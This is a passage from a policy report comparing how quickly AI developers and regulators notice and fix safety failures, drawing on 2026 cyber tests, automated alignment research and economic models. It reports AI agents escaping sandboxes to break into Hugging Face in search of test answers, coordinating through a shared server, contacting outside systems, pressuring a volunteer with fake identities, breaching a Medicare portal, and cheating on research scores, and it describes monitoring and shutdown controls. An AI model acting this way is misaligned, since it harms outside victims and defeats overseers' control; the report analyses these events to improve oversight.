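The staffing estimate was made when public testers had little track record. In December 2026, UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network to date. Earlier networks contained a weak path that the designers had planted for models to find, but Zero Energy had none and followed many of the practices that security specialists recommend. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

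| Model | Runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

UK AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that only in April did Claude Mythos Preview become the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. In the new tests, the successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks. AISI judged that the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability.

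UK AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. The network also had no defenders responding to the attack, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. Even so, a public institute with around 100 technical staff tested a leading developer's newest model before release and measured a dangerous ability in it. This is good evidence that developers aren't the only ones with the resources to examine frontier models.

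If the median costs are typical, the successful runs used only about $6,700 of model time in total. The main expense was the five months of skilled work, which UK AISI may not benefit from for long. Henry de Zoete, its chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the network to last much longer than it did. When two models succeed on every run, their success rates can't distinguish them from each other or from a stronger model. A public tester therefore needs to budget for replacing its tests as well as running them.

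### Automated researchers

UK AISI's test revealed a danger but not how to fix it. Searching for remedies has traditionally meant paying researchers to propose methods, run experiments and try again. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave much of that work to AI agents.

The agents worked on ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). For each fault, four agents surveyed existing research. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods. Each method got about half an hour of training on one powerful chip, and a separate program scored the result on three to five tests of the fault. The agents could read one another's results before their next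 attempt.

The scoring made it hard to succeed by improving on only one test. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score each method closed, and took the geometric mean across tests. A method that closed half the gap on three tests and none on a fourth scored zero, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 37.5%. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

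For all ten faults, the leading method beat the original model on a further test the agents never saw. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further checks also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

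The contest wasn't equal, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. The researchers couldn't see their results and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have been lucky. For a public body, the price matters more. Running five agents for 48 hours cost $960, at about $4 an hour each, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200, at $150 an hour. The agents also needed about 75 hours of training time on the chip, which is well within the means of UK AISI or even CAISI.

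People still have to monitor the agents. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to get a better score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from those attempts. But they note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and agents that tried harder might be caught less often.

### Would a regulator with the same models catch up?

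The agents did well partly because they didn't need good judgement. They could try a mediocre idea, see a low score and move on. Many questions in AI safety have no such score, and models seem much weaker on those.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the 60% is about ten points, so the best model may have been barely better than guessing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had broken into UK AISI's network on every run, scored below chance.

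*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness in models' own proposals. It compared more than 90,000 proposals from six models with papers that researchers later published in 2026. The models could pick up a field's tasks and methods but rarely proposed the concrete approaches that its researchers pursued. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which proposals came from AI, gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared, which suggests that the models had not simply found good ideas that people had overlooked.

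Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that handing hard-to-check research to AI agents could also produce a convincing case for a system's safety that contains serious errors neither people nor agents notice. They think this could happen even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. A regulator that used the same agents as the developer might then repeat the developer's mistakes and treat the agreement as confirmation.

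So access to the same models would close part of the gap. A regulator or public testing institute could search cheaply for remedies to faults it can already measure, try them on open models, and give those that work to every developer. On its own, it could not apply them to a closed model. In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic could do this because it had the unfinished model, but an outsider would have needed its permission.

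Assuming that regulators have the same models is also generous, since developers have stronger systems in-house than the ones they sell. A developer could run a hundred agents for every one that a regulator can afford. This would give it a large advantage in finding new measures, but a much smaller one in checking whether a particular measure works. A regulator that rents its agents from a firm it supervises also depends on that firm for its tools. The British biosecurity programme may face this problem when its credits run out. Open models would reduce that dependence but would be somewhat less capable.

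If agents stay this cheap, a public body should probably spend its next million pounds on people who can design a good test and recognise a bad result. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study had nothing to improve until someone had chosen the ten faults and found ways to measure them. A public body can do that work without owning a frontier model, and every developer can use the test.

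## Measure how quickly each can act

A test that every developer can use still helps little if its results arrive too late. Response time is easier to compare when split into the time it takes to notice a problem, diagnose the cause, fix it, and reach every firm whose systems have the same fault. In the pathogen case, a developer might notice within a day that its chatbot is answering questions it shouldn't, then need a month to work out which training papers are responsible and another month to retrain the model, while its competitors' chatbots could go on answering the same questions for years.

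Firms are usually faster than regulators at noticing, diagnosing and fixing problems, because they run the systems and can change them without asking anyone. But they can be much slower than their fastest responses suggest, and they can't make a rival act.

### Undoing an update in four days

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. The update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that users complained the model was praising almost any idea, including delusional and destructive ones. OpenAI had restored an earlier version by the night of 29 April.

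OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the sycophancy to the company's relying too much on short-term feedback from users. OpenAI was still testing lasting fixes at that point. A fuller diagnosis came out around 2 May, the date of Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI was able to remove the fault before it had finished explaining it because it had an older version that it knew to be better.

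Four days is fast for a product with 500 million weekly users, and it's hard to imagine a regulator matching it. But this case was easy. Anyone who chatted with the model could see the flattery, whereas a weakness in biological safeguards might stay hidden until someone looked for it. OpenAI also controlled every copy of GPT-4o. A developer that publishes a model for download can't make people delete the old version when it releases a better one.

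### Eight weeks before the right alarm

OpenAI was much slower in 2026, when the fault was in its own testing. It was testing how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with reduced safeguards and supposedly no internet access. The models found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates:

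- On 26 May, during training, an agent first got onto the internet without permission. An internal team saw instances of this in late May.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. On-call staff decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out a shared software server. The security team had rebuilt it by 8 July, and agents got back onto the internet the same day.
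- From 10 July, the agents used login details they had found online to get into Hugging Face's systems.
- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to start stopping the test. It made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed it on 21 July.

OpenAI responded two days after the alert on 19 July and eight weeks after 26 May. The eight-week figure is the better guide to how long outsiders were at risk, but a company describing its own response will be tempted to use the two-day figure.

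An OpenAI team had noticed the problem in May, but the leaders who handled the server outage in July did not know what that team had seen. They repaired the server, removed exposed credentials and restarted the tests without realizing that agents had been using the server to exchange messages and get online. Skipping the diagnosis had worked for GPT-4o because the old version was sound, but this time OpenAI restored a system that still had the same underlying problem.

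OpenAI also had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it used them on many training runs and not on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be somewhat generous, because OpenAI made it in August, when it already knew what to look for.

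OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first disclosure that Hugging Face's staff had detected and stopped the intrusion, and had begun reconstructing what happened, before OpenAI contacted them. The victim may therefore notice the harm a model does before the firm that trained the model does, at least when the victim is a technology company with a good security team.

### From two and a half hours to 35 seconds

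In August, OpenAI responded to the breach by announcing a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out new time limits. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

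A real incident soon tested the new limits. On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to be training offline got through a gap in the network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that US lawmakers were already pushing for AI kill switches.

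OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to a company statement in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI's safety case (its written argument that the work was safe) had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did detect this attempt, but this did little while the run kept going. OpenAI said the pause would last until it had confirmed the gap was closed and done more red-teaming.

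By November OpenAI had a central system for stopping models across its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a model's output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system also halts output if it breaks down, which is a sensible response to September's failure.

But the 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to stop the model. On 27 June the on-call staff looked at the alert and decided not to stop it, so a faster switch would have made no difference. An outsider judging OpenAI's speed should also ask how long its staff take to decide, and whether the person on call overnight may halt a costly training run without a senior colleague's permission.

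### A public body that could stop its own test

UK AISI acted quickly once it noticed the unauthorised actions in its own cyber tests that summer, which compared seven models on simulated networks with internet access enabled. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the machines on the morning of 28 July. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within about an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved.

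AISI then reviewed all 122 runs and found 10 in which agents had acted outside the test against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. In the worst case, an agent used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

AISI was slower to notice than to act. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI had no live monitoring designed to watch the test. It also admits it was too slow to reconsider its policy on internet access as models became more capable. According to OpenAI (2026), the company's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of the actions, and AISI told the company on 3 August, six days after discovering them.

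AISI took an hour to stop the test and OpenAI took two and a half hours in September, but one incident at each organisation is too little to rank them. AISI was fast because the test ran on its own machines. It could not have ended the same run inside OpenAI's research cluster. Speed at the early stages seems to depend mostly on control of the system, so a regulator that wants to act quickly would need the legal power to order a stop and the phone number of someone who can carry out the order.

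### Three months to reach a prime minister

An Australian case shows how long a government can take even to learn of an incident. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and texts released to parliament.

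OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Nobody at the agency saw the email for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, thought OpenAI had taken too long. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

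In total, news of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office, and the Australian government was responsible for nine of them. A legal duty to report within, say, three days of discovery would have saved almost four weeks. Only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI had the incident on record. The government could have saved most of its nine days by giving AI companies an emergency contact that someone checks at night.

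| Incident in 2026 | From start to the alert or record that led to action | From then until the activity stopped | From then until others were told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 54 days | OpenAI began stopping runs the same day | 2 days |
| AISI's cyber test | 3 days | About 1 hour | 6 days, for OpenAI |
| September training run | 15 minutes | About 2½ hours | Within 6 days, for the public |
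| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | Already over | At least 29 days |

The September run suggests that OpenAI's monitoring had improved a great deal since the early summer. But it was a single incident, in a place OpenAI was by then watching closely. The Medicare agent did its damage in about an hour, early on a Friday morning. Even if a monitor had raised the alarm after 15 minutes, people would still have had to do most of the work of stopping the agent.

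### Reaching the other firms

OpenAI's pauses and monitors applied only to OpenAI, but other firms had the same weakness. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. A competitor that doesn't monitor can use that computing power for something else.

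Firms have some ways to spread a fix among themselves. OpenAI has promised to work with other leading developers on shared standards, with or without government support. A shared supplier can also spread a fix. Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers, found in July that a badly configured test environment had let models onto the public internet. According to OpenAI, the same environment had produced related incidents with other developers' models, so one repair at Irregular should protect all of them. But agreements between competitors carry legal risks. TechSpot reports that Anthropic's chief executive helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit when he called for slower development and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the idea.

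A legislature can bind every firm in its market, but it may take years. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out. The proposal contained no separate rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. The act came into force in August 2024. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, with a voluntary code of practice to help firms meet them. The Commission's power to fine those developers began in August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

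The act's rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, were also due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. On that schedule, a firm could release several generations of models between when the Commission proposes a rule and when the firm has to comply.

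A legislature can also fail to act at all. On 29 September 2026, opponents in the United States blocked a bill to require safety reviews, and AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

But a regulator that already has the necessary powers can act quickly. On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data immediately, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI added privacy notices, an age check and a way for users to keep their conversations out of training. In January 2025, the Garante issued a similar order against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, two days after asking its makers for information.

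Both orders concerned privacy, and each applied to one service in one country, but they are still useful evidence on timing. The Garante didn't need a new statute, because European privacy law had already given it emergency powers, and it could order OpenAI to stop before anyone had agreed on a remedy. Much of the delay that people attribute to regulators comes from the time it takes to give them powers.

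### Counting unprotected firm-days

We can use an invented example to estimate how much protection is lost when a rule is slow but the best firms have already fixed the problem. Suppose five firms of equal size have the same fault in their models, and we follow them for 720 days. One firm fixes the fault in 2 days, two copy the fix on day 60, and two never fix it. An unprotected firm-day is one day on which one firm still has the fault.

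| | Quick firm | Two followers | Two that never act voluntarily | Unprotected firm-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2 | 2 × 60 | 2 × 720 | 1,562 |
| Rule binds everyone on day 540 | 2 | 2 × 60 | 2 × 540 | 1,202 |
| Emergency order binds everyone on day 30 | 2 | 2 × 30 | 2 × 30 | 122 |

Without a rule, the two firms that never act account for 92% of the total. If the quick firm cut its response from two days to two hours, the total would fall by less than two days. A leading developer's speed is therefore a poor measure of how safe the public is.

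The rule on day 540 removes less than a quarter of the exposure, and 540 days is optimistic for a new law, given the European timetable. The emergency order removes 92%. Each day of delay in issuing it adds four firm-days of exposure until day 60, and two per day after that.

Counting firms in this way assumes they are equal in size. If the two firms that never act have few customers, the count exaggerates the harm from something like flattery, because that harm depends on how many people use the model. For the pathogen risk, the count may understate the harm. Someone who wants to grow a pathogen can look for a chatbot that will help, so one unprotected firm may be almost as bad as five. For that risk, it would be better to count the days on which at least one firm is unprotected. There are 720 such days with no rule, 540 with the slow rule and 30 with the order.

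### When the order names the wrong fix

The emergency order looks so good partly because the example assumes that the regulator knows the right fix by day 30. Suppose instead that it orders all five firms to install a filter that doesn't work, and that the quick firm has to replace its working fix with this filter. If nobody corrects the mistake, the only protection is the quick firm's 28 days between day 2 and day 30. That leaves 3,572 of the 3,600 firm-days unprotected, more than twice as many as with no rule.

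A regulator that could never revise its order would have to be about 58% sure of the fix for the order to do better, on average, than no rule. It would have to be about 69% sure for the order to do better than waiting until day 540 for a rule that was certain to be right. Both thresholds would be higher if the wrong fix also did damage, for instance by making the model worse at medicine.

Mistakes matter much less if the regulator can correct them. If it notices the error and orders the right fix on day 90, the total is 422, far below the 1,202 of the slow but correct rule. The total stays lower than the slow rule's as long as the correction comes before about day 246. Being able to withdraw an order quickly therefore matters a lot, and an emergency order should probably expire unless the regulator renews it. The order should also let a firm keep a different measure if the firm can show that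 it works at least as well. Otherwise, the order may remove the only fix that was protecting anyone.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) once issued a fast safety order that did not fix the underlying fault. Nine days after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual. The order reached every American operator, but it left the faulty flight-control software in place. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The FAA grounded the plane three days later and did not allow flights again until November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software.

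Grounding the plane required much less knowledge than changing the manual, because the FAA only had to believe that the plane was unsafe. An AI regulator could likewise order firms to switch off a dangerous feature, or return to an older model, while their engineers look for a fix. Users would lose little if a good older version exists, as it did for GPT-4o. Otherwise, every user loses the feature until the engineers find a fix, which took twenty months for the 737 MAX.

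## Check whether a firm gains by acting on what it knows

A firm can know about a danger, and have the staff to deal with it within a day, but still do nothing because it would lose more than it gained by acting. Suppose the developer of the pathogen chatbot has learned from its experiments which biology papers to remove. Removing them would make the chatbot slightly worse at medicine, and the doctors who pay for it would notice. Most of the people who might catch a disease grown with the chatbot's help are not customers.

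Economists call it a market failure when firms pursuing profit don't do something that would be worth more to people than it costs. Several market failures affect AI safety, and they discourage different kinds of safety measures.

### What the market leaves out

Developers have good commercial reasons to prevent harm to their own customers. When GPT-4o began flattering people, users complained and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. But people who aren't customers, such as potential victims of a homemade pathogen, can't put the same commercial pressure on a developer. The market therefore provides too few measures that mainly protect third parties, such as refusing a paying user's dangerous request or checking who is renting a model that can hack. The threat of a lawsuit gives firms some reason to take these measures, but less if they couldn't pay the damages.

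A race for market share discourages measures that take time, such as longer testing before release. Suppose two developers are considering an extra month of tests. The tests would save each developer $15 million overall by preventing accidents it would have to pay for, but if only one waits, the other takes $50 million of its sales. If a firm expects its rival to wait, it gains more by releasing early ($50 million) than by waiting ($15 million). If it expects its rival to release early, it would lose $35 million by waiting. So both release early, and each ends up $15 million worse off than if both had waited. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the same pressure on voluntary commitments: when one laboratory weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow.

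The market undersupplies safety research that rivals can copy, such as general methods and tests that work on anyone's model. If an experiment costs $10 million and its result is worth $4 million to each of five developers, none of them will pay for it alone, although together they would gain a net $10 million. A developer that could keep the result secret and use it to win customers would have more reason to run the experiment, but the other four developers' models would stay unsafe. This is less of a problem when experiments are cheaper. Chen and colleagues paid $960 to run five agents for 48 hours, and any of the five developers would pay that much for an experiment. An insurer that covered all five might pay too, and Cristian Trout examines this kind of role in his study of insurance.

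Firms also share a reputation. Bengio and colleagues note that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust in AI and slow its adoption, so one firm's accident can drive away other firms' customers. If a firm with 2% of the market causes a scandal that shrinks every firm's sales by the same proportion, it bears only 2% of the loss. Small firms therefore have too little reason to guard against rare, conspicuous accidents. Large firms have some reason to help them, such as by giving away safety tools, unless they expect to gain the small firm's customers after a scandal.

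### A model of what profit will pay for

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out how much safety firms will buy when they care only about profit. In this setup, one provider rents its AI model to several competing downstream firms (deployers, in this report's terms). Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot lowers their costs but sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation.

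The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then bargains with it over a fee, decides how much safety training to add using its own data, and competes for customers. An agency's cost per unit of sales, before the fee, is

cost = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

Here *k* is the number of training examples the agency collects and *n* is the number the provider collects. The cost *a* would remain even with perfect training, *b* sets the size of the accident costs that training can reduce, and β sets how quickly training reduces them. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general examples fit the agency's work less well than the agency's own examples do. If ρ is one half, 10,000 of the provider's examples do as much good as 100 of the agency's.

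In the main version of the model, the provider pays nothing when the chatbot causes an accident. It still gains from making the chatbot safer, because agencies value a safer chatbot more and the provider can bargain for part of that extra value. Suppose $300,000 of safety training would save five agencies $100,000 each, and the provider can bargain for half of the savings. It would collect only $250,000 and so would skip the training, although the provider and agencies together would have gained $200,000. The agencies as a group would be willing to make up the difference, but each bargains separately. This example ignores how the savings affect competition between the agencies, which can give the provider more reason to invest, so Tsoy concludes only that the provider *may* invest too little.

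Competition gives the agencies a stronger motive, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can expand and take business from its rivals. With five agencies whose services are moderately good substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the formulas imply that when one agency gains a dollar from lower costs, its four rivals lose 57 cents between them. The agency ignores their loss, so if β is 1, it aims for 53% more safety training than would maximise the whole industry's profit.

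This is too much safety if we judge by industry profit, but that is a low standard. If we also count what customers gain from lower prices, the agencies in this example do about 3% too little. More competitors don't always mean more safety. Going from two agencies to five lowers each agency's target by about 17%, because each sells less and so gains less from making a sale safer. With enough agencies the total rises again, since the provider has more customers to pay for its training.

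Tsoy also works out the effects of several policies, assuming perfect enforcement:

| Policy | Effect on the finished chatbots | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard for the agencies' chatbots | Safer, if the standard is above what the agencies would choose | Agencies may give up the chatbot if the standard is too strict |
| Minimum standard for the provider's model | No change until the provider's training alone exceeds the agencies' target, then safer | The provider may leave the market |
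| Larger fines for accidents | Safer | Lower profits, so slower adoption |
| Subsidy for the agencies' training | Safer, if the agencies are doing some | Public money |
| Subsidy for the provider's training | Safer, if the agencies have stopped doing their own | Public money |

In the second row, the agencies respond to a safer model by adding less training of their own. As long as they still add some, the finished chatbot is exactly as safe as before. An auditor who examined only the provider's model would record an improvement. The requirement can still save money, because the provider does once what five agencies would otherwise do separately. By contrast, a subsidy that paid a quarter of the agencies' training costs would raise their target by about 15% if β is 1.

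In this model, shifting part of an existing liability from the agencies to the provider would change only the fee, which would rise to cover it. That result depends on everyone being able to pay and bargain.

The main analysis also assumes that the agencies are identical, so it leaves out the firms that most need someone to bring them safety measures. In an appendix on firms that differ, an agency's target rises with its sales and with the accident costs it faces. If β is 1, an agency with a quarter of another's sales would choose half as much safety training, and one with no reputation to lose would choose even less. A model with five identical agencies can't show these differences, or a careless agency driving a careful one out of business.

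### When strangers bear the cost

The cost *b* includes only the accident costs that the agency bears. Suppose each accident also costs strangers nine dollars for every dollar it costs the agency. The agency still does the same amount of training, but if training can reduce all of the strangers' losses, the best amount for everyone is now about three times what the five agencies choose. Competition doesn't close this gap, since it only makes agencies keener to cut their own costs. If strangers bore all the accident costs, the agencies would do no safety training, and the provider couldn't charge them extra for a safer model.

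Tsoy makes a similar calculation for harm to consumers that fines don't cover. Some of this harm may remain however good the training is. Safer chatbots also lower the agencies' costs, so the agencies sell more, and any remaining harm grows with their sales. The best amount of training could then be lower than it first appears.

Tsoy limits the model to everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risks. The model also has no release dates, so it can't represent a race to launch first. I would therefore trust its fairly encouraging result about competition when the risk is a chatbot misquoting a cancellation policy, but not when the risk is a chatbot helping someone grow a pathogen.

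### Restraint that no law required

Firms sometimes protect strangers without a legal order. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5%.

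The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%, so the released version kept about five-sixths of the improvement in hacking ability. It also remained a strong product, scoring 65.7% on a coding test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, on the day of the announcement, that only Opus 5.5 scored higher on the index kept by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's sacrifice was probably modest, but we would need the uncut version's scores on the same tests to know.

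Moonshot was also under pressure from governments. UK AISI and CAISI had jointly tested Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards didn't block offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In July the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. A week before the announcement, China had proposed export controls on AI technology for generating malware, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on Reuters' reporting. No law required the cuts, but Moonshot had reasons to look responsible to the US and Chinese governments.

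Moonshot aimed not to push the limits of what freely available models can do in hacking. This standard is weaker than it sounds, because it would let Moonshot release a more dangerous model whenever a competitor did so first. By Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7%, so the cuts took K3.1 Pro from above its rival to below it. The cuts may not last, because anyone who has the model's weights can try to train the missing material back in. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were available.

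Anthropic probably gave up more revenue in April 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. It let only selected organisations use the model, to secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but a less clear gain in finding them. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic therefore gave up about two months of wider sales. But holding back a model because it is too powerful also advertises its power, and outsiders can't easily tell how much that mattered.

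Moonshot and Anthropic both announced their restraint. Firms that reject a precaution don't usually announce it, so examples like these make firms look more careful than they are on average.

### Whether firms keep their promises

A fairer test is to check every firm in a group that made the same promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, did this for 16 companies that signed eight commitments, most of them in 2023. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions about what a company had done, and gave a point for each "yes" supported by the company's own public documents up to the end of 2024. For example, a company got the point for empowering its trust and safety team only if it named such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources or real authority.

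The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. Some of the individual results are more useful for judging motive:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report uses the model is unsuitable for | 15 |
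| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Red-team for every risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |

Every company reports what its model can do, which also helps sell it. Far fewer show evidence of work that mainly protects outsiders. Watermarking and similar ways of marking AI output are an exception. They largely protect people who never bought the product, yet the eight companies that make audio or images scored an average of 84% on them. Six of the eight help steer the same standards body, and a shared standard may have made the work cheaper and left no company at a disadvantage.

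These scores measure disclosure, so a company that scored zero may have done the work without disclosing it. This is especially likely for the security of model weights (the files that contain a trained model), where the average was 17% and secrecy can be sensible. The scoring also required much judgement. Two of the researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 76% of them before discussing the rest, compared with about half expected from guessing.

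A firm can also avoid breaking a safety commitment by changing it. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and note that most AI risk management is still voluntary. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of these frameworks at seven companies. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments, so the frameworks didn't simply shrink. If we count each addition as a strengthening, the 75% share falls to 48%.

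Readers often couldn't tell what had changed, which is more worrying. When companies published accounts of their revisions, they failed to clearly identify 64% of the significant changes and gave no indication at all of 30%. They failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. For example, Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from its threshold for models that accelerate AI research, while announcing that it had sharpened its definitions. Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening commitments it had made unilaterally, but didn't mention in its account that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

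Language models did much of the coding for this study, and no second person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Zhu also draws no conclusion about the companies' intent. A company may weaken a promise because the promise was badly designed, or because competitors never made a similar one. To tell which, an assessor would need the old and new versions of the framework and the company's reasons for each change.

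### Questions for an assessor

When a firm hasn't adopted a safety measure, an assessor needs to find out whether the firm didn't know enough or didn't want to adopt it. Better information may be all the firm needs if it didn't know enough, but it won't do much if the firm was unwilling.

| Question | Suggests a lack of knowledge | Suggests a lack of motive |
|---|---|---|
| What did the firm do when someone told it about the danger? | It started work on a fix | It asked for more evidence and kept selling |
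| Does it use the same measure elsewhere? | No | Yes, where its own money is at risk |
| Who would pay for an accident? | The firm or its customers | Strangers |
| Would it adopt the measure if every rival had to? | It still doubts that the measure works | Yes |
| Why did it never run the relevant test? | Nobody had thought of the test | Somebody proposed it and a manager refused |

No single answer is conclusive. The first question is probably the most useful, because a public testing institute can tell a firm about a danger and see whether it acts. But the assessor has to choose the danger carefully. OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, but those flaws put its own users at risk and were evidently quick to fix. We can infer little from this about how fast OpenAI would adopt an expensive measure that protected only people who don't use its products.

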